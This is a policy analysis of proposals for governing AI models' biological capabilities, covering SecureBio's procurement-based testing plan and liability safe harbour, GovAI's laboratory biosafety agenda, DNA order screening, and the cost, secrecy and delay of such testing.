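SecureBio wants the government to use its buying power. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the nonprofit argues that a sudden jump in biological ability would catch officials unprepared, as Anthropic's Mythos did with its hacking ability. Its main example is what happened after Anthropic released Fable to the public. Officials feared that people could get around the safeguards, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic withdrew Fable worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions but kept the right to impose them again.

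SecureBio expects biology to be harder to handle than hacking. A hacking tool can do damage directly, so officials can recognise a dangerous one fairly easily. A biological model helps people to varying degrees with work they must still do in a laboratory, so there may be no single moment when it becomes dangerous.

SecureBio proposes that federal policy require an independent biological evaluation of any model the government buys or deploys. Developers that submit their models to testing and fix the problems would get some protection from lawsuits. It also wants standard tests, run in the same configuration every time, and a national system of managed access so that unverified users do not get advanced biological abilities by default.

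Governments routinely set conditions on what they buy, and most large developers want their business, so the purchasing rule could reach those developers without a licensing system. But it would miss a developer that does not sell to the government, including a university that puts a protein model online. The choice of which version to test also matters, because the version supplied to the government may have more or fewer safeguards than the public one.

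Protection from lawsuits is more contentious. A developer that fears being sued over what a test finds may prefer not to run it, and a safe harbour would remove that fear. But no test can cover every use. If a model passes and then contributes to a disaster through a route the testers missed, the victims could find it harder to get compensation. The developer would also have less reason to keep looking for problems after the test. A narrower protection that lapsed if the developer ignored later warnings would preserve more of that incentive.

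A Virginia state commission is studying whether expert bodies could run a voluntary scheme that checks AI systems against safety benchmarks and gives those that pass a seal of approval. A reader of SecureBio's post asked how an assessor could prove that a higher benchmark score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. Nobody can yet do so. Until someone finds what SecureBio calls "correlates of uplift", a seal for biology could certify only that a model had passed certain tests.

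SecureBio and GovAI have a financial interest in official testing. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the EU AI Office had chosen it to develop biological evaluations as part of a consortium that includes GovAI. SecureBio had earlier won a similar award from CAISI. Few groups have the expertise for this work, so the same ones tend to advise governments and receive their contracts.

### Laboratory safety and DNA orders

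Other policies would reduce harm even if a model's tests had missed something. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from August 2026, argues that policymakers have focused on deliberate misuse and should give more attention to accidents. AI lets more people attempt ambitious experiments, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with harmless intentions but weak precautions.

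The number of accidents could grow faster than the number of laboratories. Suppose that 1,000 established laboratories each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, which makes 10 accidents on average. If AI helps another 1,000 laboratories to start similar work, and their inexperience makes the risk 3% each, the total rises to 40. Twice as many laboratories would then have four times as many accidents. (These rates are invented.)

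GovAI proposes four first steps. Laboratories would need a safety certificate before using AI models with high-risk biological abilities. A central registry would collect accidents and near misses involving AI. Insurers, funders and investors would take safety standards into account. Automated laboratories would have containment rules, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

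These steps do not require anyone to judge a user's intent, which Anthropic found difficult in the cases it disrupted. They would also make careless or unauthorised work easier to notice. But a determined attacker would not apply for a certificate, and GovAI presents laboratory safety as a foundation for measures against misuse, not a replacement for them.

Checks on DNA orders work on a similar principle. Many biological projects need DNA that a specialist company makes to order, and the company can check the order and the customer before shipping. The AI Action Plan calls for institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that do this. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of US biosecurity, treats these checks and laboratory regulation as part of prevention, and has separate chapters on detecting outbreaks, tracing their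 source and responding to them.

The check is attractive for AI policy because it happens late, when the supplier doesn't need to know which model the customer used, how the customer worded the questions or whether AI was involved at all. The check's mistakes are also less likely to coincide with those of an AI company's filters, because the two are applied to different things.

Order checks cover a project only if it needs made-to-order DNA and the supplier carries out the checks. They also produce false alarms, which waste legitimate customers' time. They make any single gap in a model's tests less worrying, but they don't justify ending the tests.

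### Cost, secrecy and delay

Companies that face these rules can generally afford to test. Two laboratory trials a year on the scale of Active Site's would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue less than 1% of that revenue, and the largest developers a far smaller share. For a university group, one trial could cost more than building the model. In its submission, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security therefore suggested that the government or an outside provider supply ready-made tests for biological models, with expert reviews to identify which models need them. It argued that a common set of tests would also be fairer to developers and easier to update. The center accepted that even with such a set, nobody could practically test for every harmful ability.

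Secrecy is harder to avoid, but Illinois has a partial answer. Developers there may withhold some information from published documents but must keep the unredacted text for five years. Regulators could do something similar with biological tests by publishing the type of task, the number of runs, the comparison group and the version tested, while keeping the questions secret. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that this is possible.

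Some researchers have good reason to fear that stricter rules would slow their work, as Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 already have. A national system of managed access could make such restrictions less arbitrary by replacing each company's rules with one application, but it could also shut out scientists at small institutions or in countries it does not recognise. GovAI's safety certificates would add another requirement, though laboratories that already meet good standards might satisfy it easily.

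Longer testing before release also delays benefits. If every model waited 30 days for a government test while companies kept training new ones, users would always be about a month behind, but the delay would not grow with each model. Most biologists may find that delay minor. A month is still short for safety testers, since Active Site's participants needed eight weeks for the laboratory work alone. Requiring a full laboratory trial before every release would delay each model by many months.
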